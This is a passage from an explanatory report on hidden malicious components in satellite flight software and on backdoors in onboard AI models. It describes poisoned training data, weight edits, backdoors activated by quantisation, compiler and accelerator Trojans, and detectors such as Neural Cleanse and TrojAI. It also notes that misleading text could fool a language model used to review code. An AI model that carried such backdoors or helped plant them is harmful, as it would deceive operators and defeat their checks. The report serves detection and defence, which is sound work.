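The first is a monitor that detects unusual activity. The researchers built a limiter that slows a component down and logs a warning if it sends too many messages (for example, 100) in a short time. But they put the limiter inside the malicious component, and a real attacker would leave it out.

The second is a list of the messages that each application is allowed to receive. The prototype has a similar flaw, because the application checks its own requests. For the list to be effective, the bus would have to enforce it.

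The third is a filter on system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. The filter would block the temporary file in the fifth attack, but the researchers couldn't get it working in NOS3 because of compatibility problems.

They report no detection rates, false alarms or processing overhead for any of the three, so these are preliminary defences that still need proper tests. Other teams are working on stronger isolation. *Porting NASA's core Flight System to the Formally Verified seL4 Microkernel* describes an attempt to run cFS on an operating-system core that researchers have mathematically proved correct. SwRI, a research institute in Texas, set out to divide a cFS system into isolated segments with as little access as possible and study the effect on performance.

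### A component that replaced the star tracker

In *Silent Subversion*, a March 2026 follow-up by the same group, Vanlyssel and colleagues built a component called SOLO that posed as a minor device, such as a health monitor, and later took the place of the star tracker.

SOLO did nothing malicious for a set time after start-up. It then waited for the ground to send the ordinary command that switches on the star tracker. When the command arrived, SOLO switched the real tracker off and began publishing its own orientation data once a second, in the real tracker's format. It also sent false status reports showing that tracker as working. COSMOS accepted all of this as star tracker data.

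The ground logs would not help an investigator much, because they contained the operator's commands and the false data but not the internal command that switched off the real tracker.

The experiment showed that ground software would accept the false data, which isn't very surprising, because COSMOS checks only the format. It didn't show whether the satellite would then point the wrong way, which Vanlyssel and colleagues left for tests with real hardware.

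*The Compromised Satellite Peripheral Dilemma* (McAmis, Willison and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, provides some evidence on this. The team simulated a satellite with three star trackers, one of them malicious. The malicious tracker was a separate device that could only send data to the flight computer, a weaker position than SOLO's. When it sent false orientations, the satellite never reached its target orientation, even with two working trackers and standard limit checks on the data.

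### How far the evidence goes

These studies are good evidence that common flight software won't confine a malicious component, but weaker evidence about whether integration tests would catch one. Vanlyssel's group wrote the malicious components, chose their delays and ran the integration tests, so a component set to activate after the tests was bound to pass.

The tests in *Silent Subversion* were also undemanding. SOLO passed because it compiled, started normally, sent correctly formatted data and caused no warnings, and none of the tests checked for hidden behaviour. Some small missions may test little more than this, but a well-funded builder that suspected tampering would test much more.

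The navigation trigger in *SpyChain* may have been particularly easy to set off. The paper describes it as a sign that the satellite has reached orbit, but in the paper's log, the trigger fires just after the navigation receiver gets a command to switch on. If receiving navigation data was enough to set it off, an ordinary test of the receiver would have started the attack on the ground. A serious attacker would probably also check the altitude or speed.

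The researchers also couldn't use NOS3 to test whether the satellite's legitimate operators would notice the extra transmissions, which would use power and radio time on a real satellite. The simulator's radio always transmits to the same ground station, so they had to assume that this station belonged to the attacker. A natural next step would be to repeat the attacks on a platform like the one in *Space Cybersecurity Testbed* (2025), which has a real CubeSat with modifiable flight software and a real radio link.

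SpyChain and SOLO got past tests that weren't looking for them. It's still unknown how they would do against the following ones, which are.

### Making a dormant component act

The simplest approach is to give the component inputs indicating that the mission has begun. For a countdown, this means advancing the clock. NASA's *Enabling Technology* describes a simulator, built on the same architecture as NOS3, that can run unmodified flight software at up to 300 times normal speed. At that speed, the 194-day counter described earlier would fill in about 15 and a half hours, and a five-year mission would take about six days.

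Testers have to run the simulated clock through the whole period without restarts, because just changing the date can miss a trigger. A countdown counts seconds since start-up and may ignore the date, and a trigger set for 3 March won't fire if the tester jumps from January to July. Testers also have to repeat ordinary commands during the run. SOLO, for example, would have stayed inactive after its delay until someone switched on the star tracker.

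This works for software that the tester can run in a simulator. A purchased reaction wheel has its own processor and clock, which the tester usually can't speed up. The alternative is to run the hardware for weeks without turning off the power. A month-long run would expose a three-week countdown but not a three-month one.

A signal generator can test for navigation triggers by feeding the receiver the radio signals it would pick up in orbit, at an altitude of 500 kilometres and a speed of 7.6 kilometres per second. One simulated orbit would probably set off all three of SpyChain's navigation triggers, but a trigger can also depend on location. A satellite in low orbit crosses the equator about 30 times a day, so it passes over a particular 100-kilometre stretch of the equator only about once every two weeks. The test therefore has to cover many orbits. It should also include other flight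 conditions, such as eclipses, temperature changes and, for the coastal satellite, realistic images of ships.

The components have to run together during these tests, because the transmitting half of a pair may do nothing without its partner. If the satellite has 18 components, running them all at once covers all 153 pairs, so the builder doesn't have to test each pair separately.

An attacker who expects such tests can choose a more specific trigger. Suppose a trigger requires four particular commands in a row and the satellite accepts 500 different commands. There are 62.5 billion such sequences, and trying them all at 300 commands per second would take more than six years. As with chips, each condition added to the trigger multiplies the amount of testing needed.

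### Fuzzing and binary analysis

Fuzzing is an automated approach to the same problem. A program sends a component huge numbers of altered inputs and monitors its behavior. Better fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep altering the inputs that reach new code.

If a trigger is a secret 32-bit number, a fuzzer without this feedback would need about 50 days to try every possibility at 1,000 inputs per second. If the code compares the number one byte at a time and the fuzzer can see when each byte matches, it can find the bytes separately in at most 1,024 attempts. An attacker can prevent this by comparing a cryptographic hash of the number, because the feedback then doesn't show which bytes of a guess are correct.

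Fuzzing doesn't require source code. *SpyChain* mentions that researchers fuzzed software from OPS-SAT, a European Space Agency satellite, by running the compiled program in an emulator. But fuzzers usually look for crashes, and a hidden function may run without causing one. The tester therefore has to add rules for the fuzzer to check, such as "this component must never write to the radio".

Symbolic execution treats a program's input as an unknown and calculates which values would lead to each part of the code. If some code runs only when 3x + 7 = 100, the tool can solve for x and find that it must be 31. The method can reveal a trigger that random inputs would almost never hit, but it struggles with large programs because even forty independent yes-or-no decisions produce about a trillion possible routes through the code.

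An analyst can also read the compiled program, using tools that translate it into something closer to source code. The analyst should focus on what the program could do, regardless of what triggers it. A star tracker driver needs to read a data link and publish orientations. If it also contains instructions for sending data to the radio, the analyst can ask the vendor why. The transmitting components in all five of SpyChain's attacks contain such instructions, so SpyChain seems too pessimistic in saying that examining components one at a time won't work against attacks that use two components.

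The University of New Mexico group considers this kind of work too expensive for most CubeSat teams. *SatBleed* shows that skilled outsiders can do it on real satellite radios, but the flaws it reports were accidental. A malicious vendor could encrypt the firmware or disguise the code. SOLO would also be harder to catch this way because it used only the bus, as every component does. The analyst would have to notice that the health monitor's firmware contained the star tracker's message formats.

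AI could make this work much cheaper, because language models can explain unfamiliar machine code and compare it with the vendor's documentation. Nobody seems to have published a trial on satellite components with planted triggers, so it's hard to say how well they would do. A model that is good at finding accidental bugs could still miss malicious code, which may contain no mistakes. A vendor could also add misleading names or text to fool the model. It makes sense to ask the model for specific claims that a tester can check, such as that a particular input would make the program transmit. The tester can try the input in an emulator and quickly discard a false alarm. If the model finds nothing, the tester learns much less, because the model may have missed something.

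### Recording what every component does

Triggering malicious behavior during a test helps only if testers notice the effect, so they need to record every bus message, system call and radio transmission and compare these with what each component's job requires.

The recorder should be outside the flight computer, or at least outside cFS, because a malicious application can alter the ordinary logs. When the flight software runs in a simulator, the simulator can record the messages and system calls. For the real satellite, a receiver beside the antenna can capture everything the radio transmits. If the software logged 10,000 sent packets and the receiver counted 10,240, testers need to find out where the other 240 came from.

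Recording what components do can expose some malicious ones before their triggers fire. In the fifth attack, which the researchers considered hidden, the transmitting component creates its temporary file at start-up and then checks it at regular intervals. A log of system calls would show this on the first day of testing. The malicious components also subscribe to telemetry they may not need, and these subscriptions are visible as soon as the components start.

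The table below assesses the tests from the attacks' published designs, as nobody appears to have tried them on SpyChain itself.

| Test | Attacks it could expose | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advancing the clock, all components running | 1 and 3 | Triggers that depend on events; hardware with its own clock |
| Simulating orbit and navigation signals, all components running | 2, 4 and 5 | Places, images or commands left out of the simulation |
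| Running the real hardware for weeks | 1 and 3, if the countdown is short enough | Longer countdowns |
| Fuzzing components one at a time | 2; also 1 if the fuzzer controls the clock; possibly 3 and 4 | Exact secret values; signals through unexpected channels |
| Binary analysis | Possibly all five | Disguised or encrypted code; firmware that the tester can't read |
| Recording bus messages | 3 and 4 after the trigger; suspicious subscriptions in any attack | Coordination outside the bus |
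| Recording system calls | 5 before the trigger; all five after it | Activity inside a peripheral's own processor |
| Recording radio transmissions | All five after the trigger | Effects that don't involve the radio |

Running the first two tests with all three recordings would probably catch every attack in *SpyChain*. It would probably also catch SOLO if the testers repeated the star tracker command after the delay, because the recording would show a health monitor switching off the star tracker. But these attacks are already public, and someone designing a new one could wait for a rarer event, create the temporary file later, or hide the signal in something that every component does anyway, such as the timing of its messages.

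A fair trial would resemble the one with chip photographs described earlier. One team would plant triggers in some components of a batch, another would test the whole batch without knowing how many were malicious, and both teams would publish the misses and false alarms. The first team should then read the test plan and try again, since an insider at a vendor may well know how the customer tests.

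## How an onboard AI model can be altered before and after launch

Integration tests can catch a malicious program by recording something it shouldn't do, such as sending data to the radio. This doesn't work for an AI model with a backdoor, because the model does the same kind of arithmetic with or without the trigger, and the trigger only makes its answer wrong.

### What AI models do in orbit

Most onboard models examine images. The European Space Agency's Phi-sat-1 used one to discard cloudy pictures before transmission (Kaczmarek, *AI cybersecurity*, 2025). Its successor, Phi-sat-2, launched in August 2024 with several AI applications, including one that finds ships. In July 2025, NASA tested a model on the CogniSAT-6 satellite that detected whether the ground ahead was too cloudy to be worth photographing.

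Other uses are less mature. Sierra Space's Dream Chaser spaceplane has AI features meant to let it navigate to the International Space Station and dock by itself. Models can also search telemetry for early signs of a fault, but Shigol, Peled and colleagues write in *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems* that these models currently advise operators and don't make diagnoses on their own. Computing services are the newest use. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia data-centre processor in November 2025 and has run language models on it. Customers of such a service may bring their own models, which the operator knows little about.

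Li and colleagues' survey for AegisSat shows which chips engineers use for this work. It lists 42 studies of AI on chips that combine processors with an FPGA, eight of them about detecting clouds.

| Chip family | Studies | Cloud detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zynq UltraScale+ | 22 | 3 |
| Zynq 7000 | 15 | 3 |
| Versal | 4 | 0 |
| Intel Cyclone V and Arria 10 | 4 | 2 |

Three studies used two families, so the numbers add up to 45. The numbers reflect what researchers build on, which may differ from what is flying. The two Zynq families deserve the most attention because researchers have demonstrated attacks on AI accelerators on both.

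### A cloud detector that deletes the evidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coastal satellite takes 100 images a day. Before its ship detector runs, a second model estimates how much of each image is cloud, and the flight computer deletes any image that is more than 70% cloud. On a typical day it deletes about 50 images, which roughly halves the data the satellite has to send.

An attacker who wants to hide activity at one harbour could give this model a backdoor that makes it classify a clear image of the harbour as cloudy. The satellite would then delete the image and log it as, say, 88% cloud. The operators would see 51 deletions that day instead of 50, but the daily count easily varies by ten. They couldn't check the decision because the image would no longer exist.

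The opposite mistake, calling a cloudy scene clear, is much easier to notice because a picture of clouds arrives on the ground. An operator who judges the model only by the images it sends down will therefore never see the clear scenes it wrongly labeled cloudy.

### Training data

Training the model starts with images that people have labelled as clear or cloudy. An attacker can poison this data by adding a trigger, such as a small white square, to some of the clear images and labelling them cloudy. The model then learns to recognise real clouds, but it also learns to associate the square with cloud.

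In *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery*, Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried this on about 27,000 small images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, which record 13 bands of light. They put a white square in the corner of 10% of the training images in each class and relabelled those images as rivers. The trained model did well on ordinary images but classified almost any image with the square as a river. They assumed the victim had paid an outside company to train the model and then checked its accuracy on a private set of images. That check misses the backdoor because none of the private images contains the square.

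A signature on the dataset wouldn't reveal the false labels, and they are hard to spot by eye. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* cites evidence that up to 30% of a dataset's labels may be wrong by accident. Cloud labels probably contain more errors than most, because people disagree about thin cloud. A reviewer who finds a clear scene labelled cloudy therefore has little reason to suspect an attack.

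Poisoning also works on models that find objects. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *OOBA*, shifted the boxes that mark objects in training images, so that the trained model misplaced its own boxes when the trigger was present. The shifted boxes included more background, which helped the model learn the trigger even for tiny objects.

However, *BadDet+* (2026) argues that gaps in evaluation made earlier attacks on object detectors look stronger than they were. It reports that poisoned data alone was not enough, even with a much larger share of poisoned images. Its own attack adds a penalty to the training process, so the attacker has to control the training as well as the data. If this is right, a contractor who trains the whole model is a bigger threat than someone who adds a few poisoned images to a public dataset. Poisoned data alone may be enough against the cloud detector, which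 only has to label a scene, not locate objects in it.

### Whether a trigger survives a real photograph

Islam's group added its triggers by editing image files. Lian's *Comparison of digital attack and physical attack* distinguishes this from a physical attack, in which the attacker changes the target or the way the sensor captures it. Sentinel-2's sharpest bands have 10-metre pixels, so a physical trigger in the form of a square five pixels wide would have to be 50 metres across on the ground. The attacker would also have to make it appear in the same corner of the image each time.

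Some digital triggers are almost impossible to build as physical objects. Islam and colleagues also hid triggers in only some of the 13 bands, which made them harder for existing defences to find. One of the chosen bands was the cirrus band, which satellites use to see high, thin cloud. Water vapour lower in the atmosphere absorbs most light of this wavelength, so an object at the harbour would barely show up in this band.

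*Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) blended a trigger image into satellite pictures so faintly that people can hardly see it. But a 2025 survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, found that making a trigger less visible often makes it more fragile when the image goes through physical changes.

More recent work has looked for sturdier triggers. *DETOUR* (2026) used a real mug photographed from several viewpoints, and varied its size and position in the training images so that the model would respond wherever the mug appeared. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) gives examples of a backdoored model mistaking objects in aerial drone images for cars, even though the triggers took up very little of each image. Neither result involved a satellite camera.

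*SAIPAS* (2025) gives some idea of how much the viewing angle matters, although it did not involve a backdoor. It simulated physical changes to targets meant to fool radar-image recognition. These fooled the model 99.2% of the time when the attacker knew the viewing angles exactly, but only 37.0% of the time when the attacker had prepared the changes using views 90 degrees apart.

None of these studies placed a trigger on the ground and photographed it from orbit, so nobody knows how reliable such a trigger would be. An attacker can avoid this problem in at least two ways.

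One option is to add the trigger inside the satellite. *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack* describes a trigger added as a mark in the corner of the image, through the data link between a camera and its processor. A malicious FPGA on that link could add such a mark whenever the satellite passed over the harbour. The FPGA could also scramble the picture, but the scrambled picture would reach the ground and make operators suspicious, whereas the backdoor makes the satellite delete the picture.

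The other is to use the harbour itself as the trigger. The attacker would label many genuine, clear images of that harbour as cloudy, and the model might learn to associate its piers and coastline with cloud. This needs no added object and should work in real light and weather, because the training images already include them. But it is easier to expose, because anyone who tests the model on clear pictures of the harbour will see the error.

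### Pretrained weights and fine-tuning

A small satellite team usually downloads a model that has already learned to recognise general features from millions of images, then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of images for the task. The model's weights, the numbers it learned, may then carry a backdoor from the original training data, which the team never saw, so checking every image of clouds in the fine-tuning set would not reveal it.

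Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor, because training changes weights to reduce errors on the examples provided, and clean cloud images produce no errors that involve the trigger. *VisualTrap* (2025) found that a backdoor planted during pretraining survived later fine-tuning on clean data. The models in that study learned to find buttons on computer screens, so the result is only indirect evidence about satellite images.

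An attacker can also edit the finished weights directly. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) gave a face-recognition model a backdoor that worked at least 90% of the time by changing only five of more than ten million candidate weights. Accuracy on ordinary faces fell by 0.8 percentage points. A hash that the team had recorded beforehand would reveal this change. But fine-tuning legitimately changes many weights, so the team can learn almost nothing about tampering by comparing the files from before and after fine-tuning.

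### Reduction to low-precision numbers

Accelerators work faster with small whole numbers, so engineers round the weights, a step called quantisation. With 8 bits, each weight can take only 256 values. If the weights run from −1 to 1, these values are 2/255, or about 0.008, apart.

Quantising a model rounds its weights, which can activate a backdoor. Suppose the backdoor's trigger sends a signal of 1 through each of two connections to a neuron, with weights of 1.6 and −1.4. The neuron receives 0.2, so it does not respond if it needs 0.5. Rounded to whole numbers, the weights become 2 and −1, so the neuron receives 1 and responds. *Ten years after ImageNet* cites research on backdoors that remain inactive until someone quantises the model.

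Even thorough tests of the cloud detector before quantisation would miss the backdoor, because it doesn't work until the model is rounded. A team testing the model would also expect rounding to change its behaviour slightly. In a traffic-sign experiment by Warnecke and colleagues, ordinary quantisation reduced accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%, a drop that could easily hide some malicious errors.

### Compilation for an accelerator

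A compiler then converts the rounded model into a form that the accelerator can run. For some FPGAs, the compiler generates a circuit specifically for that model, and a malicious compiler can add to the circuit.

In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) demonstrated this with FINN, an open-source compiler that Li and colleagues list among the tools for satellite AI. They altered the compiler to add a Trojan to the circuit for the model's last layer, without changing the trained model. The Trojan counted images and, in its most damaging form, waited for the fifth before raising the score of one class so much that this class always won. On a board with a Zynq 7000 chip, the speed hardly changed, but accuracy at recognising ten kinds of object fell from 84.19% to 10.00%, which is what a model would score by always giving the same answer.

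FINN's built-in check compares the compiled model with the original, but it tests one input at a time and resets the circuit before each test, so the Trojan's counter never got past one. Running five images in a row would have exposed this Trojan. However, an attacker could set the trigger to 20,000 images, which the coastal satellite would reach after 200 days.

Ahmed and colleagues also argue that the Trojan is hard to notice from the circuit's size and power use. The circuit with the Trojan used up to 6.71% more of the FPGA's basic logic elements for a small model and up to 2.50% more for a larger one. That increase is hard to notice if the buyer has nothing to compare it with, but a second build with a clean copy of the compiler would reveal it.

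A Trojan triggered by a counter is also better suited to sabotage than to concealment. It could make the model label every image as cloudy from a certain day, which operators would soon notice, or delete every hundredth image regardless of what it shows. To hide one harbour, the Trojan would have to recognise something in the image, which Ahmed and colleagues leave to future work.

### Trojans inside the accelerator

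Even a clean model from a clean compiler can give wrong answers if the accelerator is malicious. In the main experiment of *Evil from Within*, a hardware Trojan replaced some of the weights while the model was running, without changing the stored file.

An accelerator can't hold a whole model at once, so it fetches the weights from memory in portions. The attack places a Trojan in the circuit that fetches them. When a portion arrives from an address on the Trojan's list, the Trojan substitutes its own values before the calculation starts.

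An accelerator's designers don't know which models customers will run on it, so the attack takes two steps, which different people can carry out. First, someone adds the dormant circuit during design or manufacture. Later, someone with a copy of the customer's model works out which weights to replace and loads the new values into the circuit.

Warnecke and colleagues built the Trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, running on a Zynq UltraScale+ chip. The model recognised traffic signs, and the trigger was a pattern covering 6.25% of the image. With 30 weights replaced, the model classified 78.15% of stop signs that carried the pattern as right-of-way signs. Replacing more weights raised this to about 83% at most. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed around 94%, the same as for the unaltered quantised model. The Trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24% larger and didn't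 slow it down.

The paper describes the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but this seems to be their share of the last layer, which has about 44,000 parameters. A model of this type has more than 14 million weights, so the real share is closer to 0.0002%.

On a satellite, the cloud detector would pass secure boot and attestation, because they check the file in memory and the Trojan acts after the weights have left it. The attack is most vulnerable when the attacker loads the replacement weights. Warnecke and colleagues loaded them by changing the FPGA's bitstream, but a satellite that checks bitstream signatures should reject that change. So an attacker would need a signing key, help from someone who prepares updates, or a hidden way to program the Trojan.

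Later researchers have made such Trojans smaller, partly by moving part of their function into the model. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) altered the weights so that up to three neurons gave unusually high values when the trigger appeared in an image. The model alone still classified these images correctly, so it passed tests for backdoors. A Trojan in the accelerator monitored those neurons and changed the answer. The researchers call the Trojan undetectable but ran no hardware tests on it, arguing that such tests were impractical.

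*Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) attacked spiking neural networks, which pass information in brief pulses. Two studies in Li and colleagues' survey use such networks, one of them for cloud detection. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) applied a combined hardware and model attack to a small language model. Between 50,000 and 100,000 random inputs did not trigger the attack, but random inputs are a weak test for any rare trigger.

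| Study | What it altered | Extra circuitry | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warnecke and colleagues | Accelerator | 0.24% | 78.15% of triggered stop signs misread |
| *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* | Accelerator | 62 logic elements, or 0.14% | Playing-card symbols always read as hearts |
| Amgain and colleagues | Model and accelerator | As little as 0.01% | All triggered images misread in three of the four image collections |
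| Ahmed and colleagues | Compiler | Up to 6.71% more logic elements | Accuracy down to about 10% |
| *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* | Model and accelerator | 4 logic elements and 6 one-bit memories | No activation by random inputs |

### Loading and updates in orbit

When technicians load the finished model onto the satellite, they also load the settings used with it. An attacker could lower the deletion threshold from 70% cloud to 30%, or change the brightness correction so that land looks whiter. As with the swapped labels described earlier, the model file would be unchanged. Tests on a ground computer would miss the change if that computer had its own copy of the settings.

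After launch, the team may retrain the model because the camera has aged or the original training images weren't typical. According to *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), which describes a European Space Agency competition, models that analyse telemetry need regular retraining, and each round is another chance to poison them. An attacker could falsify the telemetry on its way to the ground or alter it on a server. Tests run before launch don't cover data collected later.

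Retraining may also fail to remove a backdoor from a cloud detector. If the team retrains the model on images received from orbit, the training set won't include the clear harbour scenes that the backdoor deleted, even though those scenes might have corrected the model.

### The SpaceSec 2026 risk assessment

Shigol and colleagues presented a broader assessment of attacks on satellite AI at the SpaceSec workshop in February 2026. They adapted the FRAME method, which describes a system using a questionnaire guided by a language model. FRAME then combines each attack's feasibility, its potential harm and how often it has succeeded in published experiments.

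For satellites, the researchers added weights for how easily an attacker can reach the model. A model in users' equipment gets 1.0, one on the ground 0.7, one in the satellite's payload 0.4, and one in the bus, the part that powers and steers the satellite, 0.1. Other weights depend on the orbit and the owner. The researchers chose these values by judgement. When they tried different ones, the scores changed, but poisoning and similar attacks still ranked highest.

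They scored five applications taken from published studies. One form of poisoning was among the top five attacks for four of the applications, with an average score of 8.42. A form of evasion, in which the attacker fools an unaltered model with a misleading input, averaged 7.99 across two applications. Attacks that make a model give wrong answers scored highest for beam steering on a communications satellite (9.03) and lowest for jamming avoidance (6.97) and satellite health monitoring (7.23). The low scores are odd because the paper's summary names anti-jamming and telemetry-based fault detection as especially vulnerable.

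The assessment's descriptions allow a rough division between attacks that need access to the supply chain and those that don't, although it doesn't list them that way. Evasion, overloading a model and copying it from its answers require only a way to send inputs or see outputs. Planting a backdoor requires access to the training or the weights, and a hardware Trojan requires access to the chip's design or manufacture. Poisoning is possible with or without supply-chain access, since an attacker could bribe a data supplier or send false signals to a model that keeps learning in orbit.

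The scores are a reasonable starting point for comparing attacks from outside, but they are less useful for assessing tampering. None of the five applications processes images, so there is no score for anything like the cloud detector. The low weight for the bus is also based on the assumption that the attacker has to break in after launch, but a supplier's employee could alter the same equipment on a workbench.

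## Testing an AI model for a hidden backdoor

The usual way to test an image model is to show it pictures it hasn't seen and count the right answers. This test is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the test pictures probably don't contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one picture in a million. A test set of 10,000 pictures then has about a 1% chance of containing it, and the resulting wrong answer would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

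A backdoor may slightly reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary images, but not enough to notice. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues gave a traffic-sign model a backdoor that worked 97.4% of the time. The model still recognised 96.5% of ordinary signs, compared with 96.8% for a clean model trained the same way. A buyer usually has no clean model for comparison, and would have no reason to worry about a difference of 0.3 percentage points.

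### Reconstructing the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (2019) works backwards from the model's answers to find a trigger that the tester has never seen. In a backdoored model, one small change, such as a white square in the corner, moves almost any image into the attacker's chosen class. In a clean model, moving every image into the same class normally takes a much larger change. The tester therefore looks for the smallest change that works for each class and checks whether one class needs far less change than the others.

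The change consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the new colours, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered pixel is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where x is the original. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it completely. For each class t, a program looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's answer, ℓ measures how far that answer is from t, and |m| is the sum of the mask values, which is the size of the change. The weight λ sets how strongly the program prefers small changes. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that more than 99% of the images still ended up in class t. The program starts with a rough guess and improves it step by step, using the model's weights to work out which adjustments would help.

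The tester then needs a rule for what counts as abnormally small. Suppose a model has ten classes and the changes have these sizes (invented numbers):

20, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115, 120

The median is 97.5. The distances from it run from 2.5 to 77.5, with a median of 12.5. Multiplying that by 1.4826, a standard factor that makes the result comparable to a standard deviation, gives about 18.5. The first class is 77.5 below the median, so its score is 77.5 / 18.5, or about 4.2. This is above the usual cut-off of 2, so the tester would suspect a backdoor that targets this class. Medians are useful here because the suspicious value barely affects the midpoint and spread it is compared with.

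Wang and colleagues tested this method on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model scored above 3, and every clean one scored below 2. The method also identifies the target class, though in a face-recognition model with 1,283 people it wrongly flagged 23 others. It also reconstructs the suspected trigger as an image. In four of the models, the reconstruction was in the right place and roughly the right shape. In the other two, which had a different kind of backdoor, it was in the wrong place and much smaller than the real trigger. The reconstruction still worked as a trigger, so the tester can confirm the finding by adding it to new images.

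An attacker can make the search harder in several ways. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square beyond 14 by 14 pixels in 32-by-32 images, the target class no longer stood out. The score also failed when more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own backdoors, because small changes were no longer unusual. An attacker can also make the trigger work on only one kind of image, for example by having the model misread stop signs, but no others, as speed limits. The tester then has to search every pair of source and target classes, which takes 1,806 searches instead of 43.

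The outlier test can never flag a model with only two classes, such as the coastal satellite's cloud detector. If the changes have sizes 20 and 100, the median is 60 and both are 40 away from it. Both classes then score 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, and they would get the same score whatever the sizes were. The team would instead have to train several cloud detectors of its own on trusted data, reconstruct triggers for those, and check whether the suspect model needs much smaller changes than they do.

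Even this comparison needs care, since a clean cloud detector probably has a natural shortcut too. Clouds are white, so a modest white patch may be enough to make a clean model label an image cloudy.

### Reading weights and activations

Some detectors examine a model's weights without running the model. They calculate summary statistics for each layer, such as the largest value, the average and the spread, and pass these to a classifier trained on models labelled clean or backdoored. The statistics must not depend on the order of the neurons, because two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order.

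Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, look only at the last layer, where the model chooses its answer. The earlier layers reduce an image to a list of features, and the last layer gives each class a score:

score = (the class's weights × the features) + a constant

A backdoor works only if the trigger makes the target class score higher than every other class, whatever else is in the image. Training often achieves this by enlarging some of that class's weights or raising its bias term. The exact traces vary with the network and the trigger, so the detector, DFBScanner, combines several measures of how unusual a class's parameters are.

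The researchers tested it on more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers with 20 types of trigger. It caught 97.17% of them, wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models, and took about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. They report that *Neural Cleanse* needs more than eight days for a model with 250 classes. A test this fast could run on the satellite after every update.

If one in 100 models on a public download site had a backdoor, roughly half of DFBScanner's alarms would be false. Out of 10,000 models, it would catch about 97 of the 100 with backdoors and wrongly flag about 94 of the 9,900 without. An alarm is therefore a good reason to run slower tests, but not enough to accuse a supplier.

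The last layer may also look normal if the tampering is elsewhere, as in the attack by Amgain and colleagues, where a Trojan in the accelerator changed the answer.

Other detectors use activations, the values that neurons take while the model processes an input. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses the activations produced by the training images. A model may classify both genuine cloud pictures and clear pictures falsely labelled "cloudy" as "cloudy", but process them differently, so their activations tend to fall into two groups. This check is useful for a team that trains its own model, but a team that buys a finished one usually can't see the training images. For that situation, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues proposed a test in *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2020). The tester feeds the network a few specially designed patterns and judges from its responses whether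 it has a backdoor.

### The TrojAI trials

Most researchers test a detector on backdoors they made themselves. The main exception is TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's design and results.

The programme started in 2020. The test team, led by the US standards institute NIST, produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and arranged them in rounds that were meant to get harder. In each round, the competing teams received some labelled models to learn from, then submitted their detectors as sealed programs. NIST ran these on hidden models, using computers with no network connection. Nobody could examine the hidden models by hand. NIST also kept back another set of models to check whether teams were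 tuning their detectors to the test through repeated submissions.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The table shows selected rounds. The figures for weight statistics come from one team.

| Round | Trigger reconstruction, best result | Weight statistics |
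| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | not given |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | not given |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | not given |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | not given |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
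| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | not given |

Trigger reconstruction worked well on the image models, which are closest to those on satellites, but not reliably enough to use alone. An AUC of 0.93 means the detector ranks a clean model as more suspicious than a backdoored one 7% of the time. Weight statistics did about as well on some of the small models but clearly worse on object detectors. The perfect score for language models is less convincing because that round had only 12 hidden models.

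The results were worse for unfamiliar models. NIST ran each detector from three image-classification rounds on the other two rounds' models. One team's detector did well in the round it was built for and poorly in the other two. Another team's detectors improved with each round, and its last ones also worked well on one earlier round and reasonably on the other. These were all image classifiers with broadly similar backdoors, so a buyer with an unusual model should expect worse results than the published scores. Detectors were also very sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the number of training passes, which a buyer may not know.

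Reese and colleagues report two other problems that apply to the cloud detector. Clean models can contain "natural Trojans", which are shortcuts learned by accident from the training data, and these cause false alarms. The white patch is a likely example. The programme also found that backdoors are easier to hide in a large network that does a simple job, because many of its weights aren't needed for the job. A large pretrained network that a team downloads and fine-tunes to answer "clear" or "cloudy" is one such network.

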